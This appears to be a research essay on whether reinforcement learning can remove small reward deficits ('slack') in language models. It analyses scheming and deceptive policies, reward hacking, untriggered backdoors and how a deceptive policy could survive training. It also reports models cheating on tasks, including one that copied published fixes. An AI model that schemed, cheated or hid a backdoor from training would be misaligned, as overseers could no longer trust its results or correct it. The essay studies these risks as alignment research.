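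Training a separate model to answer directly is a fairer test. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They first cut the model's reasoning short at different points to measure how much its answer depended on that reasoning. During reinforcement learning, this dependence fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. It ended close to zero on 18 of the 40, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason.

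On the tasks where the final reasoning was both unused and too vague for another model to follow, models trained without reasoning did at least as well as models that reasoned, and scored 5.3 percentage points higher on average. Slack needn't be the reason training left this deficit of about 0.05, because the two scores come from separate training runs, and a model that reasons before every answer produces no direct answers for training to compare.

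Useless text can also become more common, because a policy-gradient update reinforces every token in a high-scoring answer. In the loan experiments, training usually made the model mention an attribute more if mentioning it tended to accompany correct decisions at the start, and less if it tended to accompany mistakes. Scheming passages could spread the same way if they happened to appear in better answers. The relevant reward gap is therefore between answers with the passage and answers without it, whatever causes the difference.

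A KL penalty can help such text survive. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat on their tasks. When trained with a KL penalty, they still wrote reasoning about how to solve the problem properly. If that reasoning had no effect on the grade, dropping it would have moved the model further from its starting point without increasing the reward.

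### Needlessly long reasoning

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that reasoning models often keep writing long after the correct answer is first recoverable, especially in mathematics. This could be a sign of slack, but only if the extra text lowers the reward.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that rewards that depend on the final answer but not on length lead to overthinking. In that setting the extra text doesn't lower the reward, so its persistence through training isn't evidence of slack.

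*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that answers grow longer even on problems that the model always solves. GRPO gives every answer to such a problem an advantage of zero, so the model can't have learned the extra length from them. The paper attributes it to habits that are useful on hard problems spreading to easy ones, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

Longer answers sometimes score lower. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), accuracy falls steadily as answers get longer. But harder problems presumably lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, so this doesn't show how much reward the model would gain by stopping sooner. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) finds the opposite pattern on selected competition problems, where going back over results was more common in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

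An intervention gives a better estimate. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) studies models whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Penalising 50 words that signal hesitation, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% without lowering accuracy. If reward depended only on accuracy, hesitation would therefore have no deficit. With the length penalty used earlier, 0.00001 per token, shortening a 5,000-token answer by that much would raise the reward by between 0.006 and 0.0115. By the episode-count rule, a model that hesitated in half of its answers would need roughly 8,000 to 28,000 episodes for the push against hesitation to exceed random drift.

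Text that survived a much longer run with a length penalty would be good evidence of slack. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* comes closest to providing this evidence, since adding a length penalty to GRPO left repeated checking largely unchanged. But checking was correlated with correct answers in those runs, so the reward for extra correct answers may have offset the length penalty.

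### Why DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed no scheming

Selection against deception might seem to explain why some reasoning models don't scheme. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* observes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning showed no trace of scheming in its ordinary training tasks, although its developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. In 2022, the author might have expected some risk of scheming from a model that knew so much about AI training and had room for long chains of thought. Partly because of this result, the author now puts the probability of scheming at about 15%, instead of 25%, for the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold.

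The post offers several explanations:

- **Pretraining on human text.** People's writing contains few agents who work hard at mathematics while secretly plotting. Reinforcement learning adds only a few megabytes of information by the author's estimate, too little to move the model far from human-like reasoning.
- **Shared weights.** The same network writes short answers and long reasoning, so a benign character in one is likely to carry over to the other.
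- **Little reward for scheming.** The author guesses that R1-Zero was already trying as hard as it could within about ten of its 10,000 training steps. The rest of training taught it better mathematical methods. Working out how the graders operated would have been difficult and would probably have helped less.

These explanations imply that scheming was extremely rare or absent from the start, and that reward did little to help it spread. None of them says that selection removed it. A very rare behaviour stays rare for a long time whether it scores slightly above or slightly below the alternative. The author even expects training not to remove scheming if researchers put it there first, as in the prediction about a short scheming passage.

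A commenter who writes as a co-author of the anti-scheming paper disputes how far the observation extends beyond R1-Zero. The o3 version in that paper tried to guess the reward explicitly and at length in many environments. The post's author replied that those environments contained pressures towards scheming, and added the qualification "in regular training environments". The commenter answered that some of them resembled tasks that developers would use for alignment training, and that in some of the other tests the model had no role or goal. The paper also made no claim about what happened across OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, and the lack of a claim isn't evidence that nothing happened there.

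The later finding that metagaming rose on capability tests supports the critic's claim about reasoning about reward. It doesn't establish scheming, which also requires a long-term goal. The critic thinks R1-Zero had no hidden, misaligned goals because developers hadn't yet trained models often enough on long tasks, which would also mean that selection didn't remove a schemer.

Another commenter objects that human-like text may be only the "frosting" on a very different process inside the network. If so, a lack of scheming in the text is weaker evidence about the model's motives. It would also be hard to tell whether training had removed a scheming policy or only the text that revealed it.

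### Behaviour that training never triggers

A model can keep a harmful behaviour through a long training run because nothing in the run triggers it. If a coding model inserts a backdoor only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and that phrase never appears in training, the behaviour has a reward deficit of zero, however badly the grader would have scored the backdoor. Its survival is therefore not evidence of slack.

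A test for slack would have to include the trigger in training, or use a behaviour that sometimes appears without it. Even occasional appearances would create a reward difference that training could act on, although the difference might be too small to have an effect during the run.

Training can change a behaviour without ever triggering it. The goblins show that an update on one kind of prompt can affect answers to another, so training on ordinary prompts might weaken or strengthen a hidden behaviour. The direction depends on how the network connects that behaviour to its answers on ordinary prompts, since the reward contains no information about the hidden behaviour.

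### How to measure the smallest removable deficit

None of the work described here directly measures the smallest reward deficit at which training can remove a policy. Measuring it would require a model that actually switches between two policies, with a reward gap that the researchers control. Researchers could start with the method used for Alice and Bob, but have both policies attempt every task and begin each answer with the policy's name, so that they could count how often the model follows each policy.

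The grader would then mark a random fraction of Bob's passes as failures. If both policies pass half of the tasks, changing 20%, 2% or 0.2% of Bob's passes gives a deficit of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. A control group with no deficit would show how much the shares move by chance.

The episode-count rule suggests how large the runs must be. With four times the number of episodes at which the push equals the drift, about 2% of runs should still have moved in the wrong direction:

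| Deficit | Bob starts at 50% | Bob starts at 10% | Bob starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 episodes | 1,100 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| 0.01 | 40,000 episodes | 110,000 episodes | 1 million episodes |
| 0.001 | 4 million episodes | 11 million episodes | 100 million episodes |

The most demanding cases would take a lot of compute even with a small model and short answers. Making Bob rare could take longer still, so the runs should continue until his share falls below a set level, such as 1%, or stops changing. Some runs should start with Bob at 99%, to test whether training is delayed as predicted when the better policy is rare.

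Each setting needs many random seeds, because Bob's share could rise or fall by luck in a single run. With no deficit, the chance that his share falls in all of five runs is about 3%, and in all of 20 runs about one in a million. The smallest removable deficit for a run of a given length could then be defined as the smallest deficit at which Bob's share falls below 1% in, say, 19 of 20 runs.

Alice and Bob must also be equally good before the grader adds extra failures. Ruling out a difference of 0.001 in their pass rates would take about two million answers from each. It would be easier to run every experiment twice, with Alice receiving the extra failures the second time, and average the results, which would largely cancel any built-in advantage. Højmark and colleagues similarly reversed the grader's preferences in their documents. Researchers would also have to check that a model that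 stops writing "Bob" has stopped behaving like Bob, for example by giving each policy a distinctive coding habit.

Comparing the three deficits would show what limits training. When the deficit is one-tenth the size, removing the policy should take about ten times as long if exact averages are a good approximation, and about a hundred times as long if noise is the main obstacle. *Physics of RL* proposes studying reward-seeking in a similar way, by creating a known difference in skill, using imitation learning to make reward-seeking reasoning common enough to study, and checking whether that reasoning takes over faster when the difference is larger.

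A further run could replace Bob with a policy that opens with 50 tokens of scheming and loses 0.00001 of reward for each of them. If this policy starts with a 50% share, the earlier estimates imply that a run as long as R1-Zero's should be enough for the push against it to overtake the drift, whether or not GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the scheming passage were still as common after such a run as it was at the start, the two-policy equations would be missing something important about how real models learn.

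## Whether more capable training leaves less slack, and whether less is better

The proposed experiment with Alice and Bob would measure the smallest removable deficit for runs of a fixed size, but developers keep changing how they train. One argument says that these changes will reduce slack:

1. Developers are running reinforcement learning on more episodes.
2. Over more episodes, the random part of the updates cancels more completely. By the episode-count rule, a hundred times as many episodes makes the smallest removable deficit ten times smaller.
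3. Developers are also training on more kinds of task. A habit that slightly lowers the reward on all of them meets the same pressure everywhere.

More capable training could also leave more slack, partly because its tasks are longer. An episode that is ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much compute, so the same budget covers a tenth as many episodes, and the smallest deficit that training can remove grows about 3.2 times. Long tasks are also harder to grade, and more of the training tasks are too easy for a stronger model to learn from. The extra thought that scheming needs may also become a smaller part of the model's work, so a schemer would lose less reward.

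### More compute, but not always more episodes

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown quickly from a low base. According to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first reasoning models used so little that training them cost only about 1% more than training their base models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for the earlier o1, and that xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

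These figures measure compute, but the episode-count rule uses the number of episodes, which few developers publish. In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 7,400 steps. They give the batch size as 2,048 prompts. The run had about 15 million episodes if that number counts answers, as their usual batch size of 768 does, or about 240 million if it counts prompts with 16 answers each.

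A more recent run appears to have used far fewer episodes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for its larger model. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and attempts averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens. The published timeline covers 30 steps. If the run ended there, it used about 750,000 episodes, a seventh as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

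For comparison, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 350 steps, with 8,192 answers per step. The table below applies the episode-count rule to all four runs, assuming that the model passes 80% of its tasks in each. The last two columns give the deficit at which the push against a deceptive policy equals the random drift.

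| Run | Episodes | Tokens per episode | Deceptive share of 50% | Deceptive share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | 15 million | Up to 14,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million | Thousands | 0.00035 | 0.0017 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.9 million | Up to 16,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0024 |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | 0.75 million | 110,000 to 150,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0046 |

So Xiaomi's run would leave in place deficits more than twice as large as DeepSeek's older run would, even though Xiaomi's run produced one of the stronger open models of 2026. The model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run. A model can evidently become much more capable in fewer than a million episodes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use many more, but they don't publish the numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports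 that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and suggests that developers have learned to use the compute much more efficiently since o1 and o3.

More efficient training doesn't necessarily leave less slack. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained a model to write research reports and graded it with detailed criteria based on evidence. After 140 steps, the model matched the average score that a comparable system, DR Tulu, reached after 1,900. The model learned its task with far less training because the grading was better, but better grading would help against deception only if the criteria happened to cover it. For any behaviour they don't cover, the smallest score deficit that training can remove is about 3.7 times as large in a run with a fourteenth as many episodes.

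### When the score levels off

Developers also have less reason to continue a run once the score stops rising. Khatri and colleagues found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the pass rate near the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted this curve to the first half of their largest run and predicted the second half closely. The estimated ceiling was 64.5%.

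Not every run levels off. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued both runs to step 350. The run on mathematics and code levelled off towards a ceiling, but the run on mathematics alone kept gaining about the same amount each time compute grew by a given factor, with no sign of a ceiling. Even without a ceiling, each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last.

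Ending a run when the score levels off, like early stopping in general, may leave a deceptive policy in place. The score also varies too much to reveal such a policy. When Khatri and colleagues repeated one of their recipes three times, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way. Removing a policy with a deficit of 0.01 and a share of 50% would add only half a point.

Some ways to raise the ceiling also affect slack. Larger batches raised the ceiling in these experiments, and they also reduce noise. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A developer who wants the best model therefore has a reason to choose longer episodes, which means fewer episodes for the same compute.

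### What variety adds

Developers have good reasons to add new kinds of task. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) separately varied the number of environments (the software and tools that a model works with), tasks, and attempts at each task. They measured loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tests. In their main setting, ten times as many environments cut the reducible loss by about 61%, compared with 45% for ten times as many tasks and 22% for ten times as many attempts at each task. The order was the same in all 21 settings they tested.

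These results concern ability, so they don't show how variety affects deception or reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, the essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge, makes a prediction about that. It classifies each episode by whether the model reasons about how to get reward or relies on task-specific methods, which the essay calls local skills. It counts both schemers and models that seek reward for its own sake as reward-seekers.

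In the essay's model, the log-odds of reward-seeking on each task rise when it earns more than the alternative. Each way of reasoning also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and both can eventually reach the same top score. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage, it must therefore become common before local skills catch up.

Variety helps reward-seeking because of transfer. When the model learns to think about the grader on one task, it also becomes somewhat more likely to do so on similar tasks. A local skill, such as a trick for one type of puzzle, may be useless elsewhere. If reward-seeking transfers better than competing strategies, each new kind of task speeds up its growth more than theirs.

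A simplified calculation with the two-policy equation gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose reasoning about the grader starts in 1% of episodes and raises the average reward by 0.1, but local skills catch up on each kind of task after a training length of 50. On a single kind of task, the habit would need a training length of about 540 to reach half of the episodes, so local skills catch up first. If a tenth of every update carries over to each other kind of task, then with K kinds of task in training the habit spreads 1 + 0.1(K − 1) times as fast. It then takes about 100 kinds for the habit to reach half of the episodes before local skills catch up, or about 1,000 kinds if it starts in 0.1% of episodes.

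*Physics of RL* calls this pattern a scaling law. The number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over forms a nearly straight line when plotted against reward-seeking's starting frequency on logarithmic axes. The paper reports similar results from simulations where the environments varied randomly in their starting skills, in how fast the model learned them and in how similar they were to one another.

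The author warns against taking the details of the model seriously. In it, reward-seeking is a single quantity, and every episode falls into one of two classes. Two further assumptions are that effects from different environments add up, and that practicing a task without thinking about reward doesn't help when the AI does think about reward. The author considers several of these assumptions unrealistic.

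A more important omission for the question of slack is that *Physics of RL* explicitly leaves out penalties for long reasoning, so its model doesn't penalize the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. One commenter wants such a penalty added, arguing that if a reward-seeker still needs the local skill to do the task, training might do better to develop that skill than to add reasoning on top of it. Another commenter thinks task-specific drives might make the best strategies easier to find, in which case reward-seeking would have no advantage even without a penalty.

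The same mechanism could work against a schemer. If scheming loses a little reward on every kind of task, and what the model learns about it on one task carries over to the rest, then every episode helps to remove it. Without transfer, variety makes scheming harder to remove. If a run divides its episodes equally among 100 unrelated kinds of task, only a hundredth of the episodes are available to remove the deceptive policy on each kind, and the smallest reward deficit that training can remove is ten times as large.

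It is hard to say how much transfer to expect. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. The Qwen model also used fewer distinct strategies after training. Across 16 answers to each of 240 questions, the average number per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

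In their mathematical model, transfer can help or hurt because the trained network favours strategies that worked on the training problems most similar to the new one. If the new problem needs a different strategy, training has made that strategy less likely. Similarly, pressure against deception could carry over from school mathematics to long programming jobs, but only if the network treats the two as similar and the deceptive policy loses reward on both.

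### Long tasks, weak grades and easy tasks

A grader can miss more in a long task. It can check a mathematics answer against a known number, but a programming task may involve changes to dozens of files. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of its reinforcement-learning budget on grading. Before training, it had one agent attempt each coding task four times and another look for correct attempts that the tests had rejected or incorrect ones that they had accepted.

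The grader will still make some random mistakes. If it misjudges 15% of both good and bad attempts instead of 5%, the reward signal keeps 70% of its strength instead of 90%, and the smallest score deficit that training can remove is almost 1.3 times as large.

Closer grading can also give different scores to attempts that a simple test would score the same. For most coding tasks, Xiaomi's grader compares the attempts that pass, partly on whether they avoid unintended effects outside the task. A backdoor that no test detects might then lower the reward if the grader detects it.

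Tasks that the model has nearly mastered provide less information. If it passes 99% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group pass in about 85% of cases, and every advantage is then zero. Khatri and colleagues left such groups out of the update, and stopped using a prompt once the model had passed it at least 90% of the time. The model's scores improved, but once a prompt is dropped, training no longer selects against a deceptive policy that fails on it slightly more often.

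The reward on easy tasks is also less noisy, which should make a fixed deficit easier to detect, but the deficit usually shrinks too. Suppose the deceptive policy always fails 2% more often than the honest one, in relative terms, and the two policies have equal shares. If the honest policy fails 50% of the time, the deceptive one fails 51% of the time, and the push overtakes the drift after about 10,000 episodes. If the honest policy fails 1% of the time, the deceptive one fails 1.02% of the time, and the push takes about a million episodes to overtake the drift.

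Developers can respond by finding harder tasks or by grading easy ones in more detail. On some tasks with high pass rates, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent had worked. Two passing attempts could then earn different rewards, so the model could still learn from the group of attempts.

### When extra thought becomes cheap

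If scheming takes a fixed amount of thought, it makes up a smaller share of the work as tasks get longer. A schemer that writes 50 extra tokens lengthens a 5,000-token answer by 1%, but lengthens a 130,000-token episode, about the average in Xiaomi's run, by less than 0.04%.

How much this lowers the reward deficit depends on how developers charge for length. A fixed penalty of 0.00001 per token would take away 0.0005 in both cases. Xiaomi's penalty instead depends on the ratio between an attempt's length and a reference length, which comes from successful attempts at the same task. It has the form

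penalty = X × [(ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ)]^γ.

Here ℓ is the length of the attempt and ℓ* is the reference length. X is the largest possible penalty, which applies once the excess reaches s. The tolerance δ is the excess that the developers allow without penalty, and γ controls how gently the penalty starts. The formula applies only to successful attempts, and the value in brackets can't go below 0 or above 1.

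Xiaomi doesn't give the values it used, but simple ones show the effect. With X = 0.1, s = 1, γ = 1 and no tolerance, an attempt that would otherwise match the reference length loses 0.001 for the 50 tokens in the short episode and about 0.00004 in the long one. With γ = 2, the penalty in the short episode is almost 700 times the penalty in the long one. With a tolerance of even 1%, neither schemer loses anything.

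This argument works best for the decision to game training, which may take no more thought in a long task than in a short one. It is weaker for checking whether the time has come to act. An agent that works for hours with access to a company's files meets more possible opportunities than a model solving an algebra problem, and it may have to consider many of them. This checking could take the same share of its thought, say 1%, in a long task as in a short one.

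### Two runs compared

An invented example shows how these changes might combine. An earlier run trains on 50 billion tokens, with 10,000 tokens per episode. A later run trains on twenty times as many tokens, but its episodes are ten times as long, so it has only twice as many episodes.

The comparison needs several more assumptions:

- The model passes half of its tasks in both runs. The tasks in the later run are harder, and the model is stronger.
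- A deceptive policy starts in 10% of episodes in both, and whatever training teaches the model about it carries over fully between tasks.
- Random grading errors leave 90% of the reward signal in the earlier run and 70% in the later one.
- A deficit counts as removable if the push against it is twice the typical drift.
- Scheming takes 300 tokens per episode away from the task. As in the earlier illustration, each doubling of useful thinking raises the pass rate by five percentage points.

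| | Earlier run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in training | 50 billion | 1 trillion |
| Tokens per episode | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Episodes | 5 million | 10 million |
| Smallest removable deficit | 0.0017 | 0.0015 |
| Part of the thinking spent on scheming | 3% | 0.3% |
| Deceptive policy's deficit | 0.0022 | 0.0002 |

The later run uses twenty times as many tokens as the earlier one, but this lowers the smallest deficit it can remove by only about 9%, because longer episodes and worse grades offset nearly all of the benefit. The deceptive policy's deficit falls by about 90%, so the later run no longer selects against the policy reliably, as the earlier run did. Selecting against it reliably would take the later run about 480 million episodes, or nearly a thousand times as many tokens as the earlier run used.

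The result depends most on the assumption that scheming takes a fixed number of tokens. If the deceptive policy instead has to spend 3% of its thinking on scheming in both runs, its deficit stays at 0.0022, and the later run selects against it slightly more reliably than the earlier one. The result also depends on how much learning transfers between tasks. If the later run divides its episodes among 100 kinds of task with no transfer between them, the smallest deficit it can remove is 0.015, and the deceptive policy survives whether scheming takes a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of its thinking.

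More capable training therefore doesn't necessarily leave less slack. In this example, the number of episodes matters less than how much thought a schemer needs on a long task. Nobody has measured how much thought that is, whereas the number of episodes is the easiest part of the comparison to measure.

### Whether less slack is preferable

To the extent that developers can control slack, they also have to decide how much they want. Carlsmith isn't sure, but leans towards less, because a developer can then be more confident about what kind of model training will produce. If training reliably leads to the highest-scoring behaviour, the developer can learn a good deal about the model by studying the reward.

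Carlsmith also criticises the hope that a model will turn out honest even though training will to some extent reward the wrong things, for example because human raters sometimes prefer a misleading answer. Slack does allow a model to depart from the behaviour that earns the most reward, but he asks why it should depart towards honesty in particular, when slack mainly makes the result more uncertain. Counting on that uncertainty to produce the goals one wants looks to him like wishful thinking.

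One possible reply, which Cotra has also heard, is that honesty is an especially simple or natural policy. Carlsmith points out that many people seem to settle on a rule such as "just be honest", although honesty doesn't always benefit them. Such a rule applies to every conversation and doesn't require keeping track of who believes what. But he is wary of wishful thinking here too, and "do whatever scores well" is also a short rule that applies everywhere.

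The argument from predictability also has a gap, because a predictable score doesn't imply a predictable motive. Geodesic simulated a model with three ways of thinking about a task. One usually failed. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, succeeded equally often in training, but the misaligned one behaved badly in new situations. Three runs with different starting mixtures looked identical in training, but only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking behaved well in the new situations. Reducing slack wouldn't have helped, because both motives scored equally well in training.

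Less slack would help if the misaligned motive earned slightly less reward than the sincere one. Geodesic suggests that this may be true of schemers, because they sometimes defect during training. Training could then gradually shift a model towards the sincere motive, even if scheming was much more common at the start. This is the best case for Carlsmith's preference, but it holds only if no dishonest policy earns more reward than the sincere one.

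### When cheating earns more than honest work

Geodesic's example with unequal rewards does not meet that requirement, because faithful work earns 0.8 on average, cheating earns 1.0, and a third policy, which fails, earns 0.

As described earlier, a model that cheats rarely enough at the start learns faithful work first. Faithful work spreads more slowly as the average reward approaches 0.8, because it no longer scores much above the average. Cheating still scores about 0.2 above the average, so it continues to spread.

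The two-policy equation gives the amount of time that a favourable start adds. The table begins after the failing policy has disappeared and shows how much training it takes for cheating to reach half of the episodes.

| Share of cheating | t under the ordinary gradient | t under the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 46 |

A rarer start therefore buys much more time under the ordinary gradient than under the natural one, though noise makes either delay less dependable.

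Carlsmith is right that less slack makes the outcome more predictable here, but the outcome is a model that cheats. Stopping early, with slack left, would give a model that works faithfully. Relying on slack is more than wishful thinking in this case, because the model worked faithfully far more often than it cheated when training began. But the developer would have to know that, and also when to stop. The developer would get little warning from the score alone, since it rises as cheating spreads, which looks like progress.

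A natural tendency towards honesty could make the protection permanent, but only if cheating starts out rare enough. Suppose something other than reward lowers the log-odds of cheating by 0.004 per unit of t. Under the ordinary gradient, this exactly offsets the pressure from reward when cheating makes up 1% of episodes. Cheating dies out if it starts below that share and takes over if it starts above, because the pressure from reward grows as cheating becomes more common. At a share of 10%, the tendency would have to be nine times as strong to hold cheating back.

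Reducing slack is also a poor way to get rid of a schemer under such a grader, because faithful work would disappear long before the schemer did. If the example also included a schemer that cheats as well as the cheating policy but scores 0.0001 lower because of occasional sabotage, the faithful policy's deficit would be 2,000 times the schemer's. When noise is the main obstacle, training needs about four million times as many episodes to detect the schemer's deficit as to detect the faithful policy's.

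A developer can instead make faithful work score higher than cheating. If the grader catches some fraction of the cheating and gives it no reward, the cheating policy earns 1 minus that fraction. Once the grader catches more than one cheat in five, faithful work scores higher, and further training favours it. A stronger model lowers this threshold. If it completes 95% of tasks faithfully, the grader only needs to catch slightly more than one cheat in twenty.

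Xiaomi took a similar approach after its model, in early experiments, sometimes repaired a program by downloading a newer version and copying the published fix. The company removed such shortcuts from the training environments and had another agent search for more until it found none that worked. During training, the grader gave zero reward to attempts it had confirmed as cheating, which stayed below 2% of the total. That figure would exclude any cheats that nobody recognised. These would still earn full reward, so training could make them more common while the measured rate stayed low.

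How early the developer repairs the grader also matters. Suppose cheating has reached 99% of episodes when the grader starts to catch 30% of it. Cheating then earns 0.7, which is 0.1 less than faithful work. But the model now rarely works faithfully, so under the ordinary gradient it takes a t of about 540 to bring faithful work back to half of the episodes. If the developer had made the same repair at the start, when cheating was at 1%, faithful work would have stayed more common than cheating.
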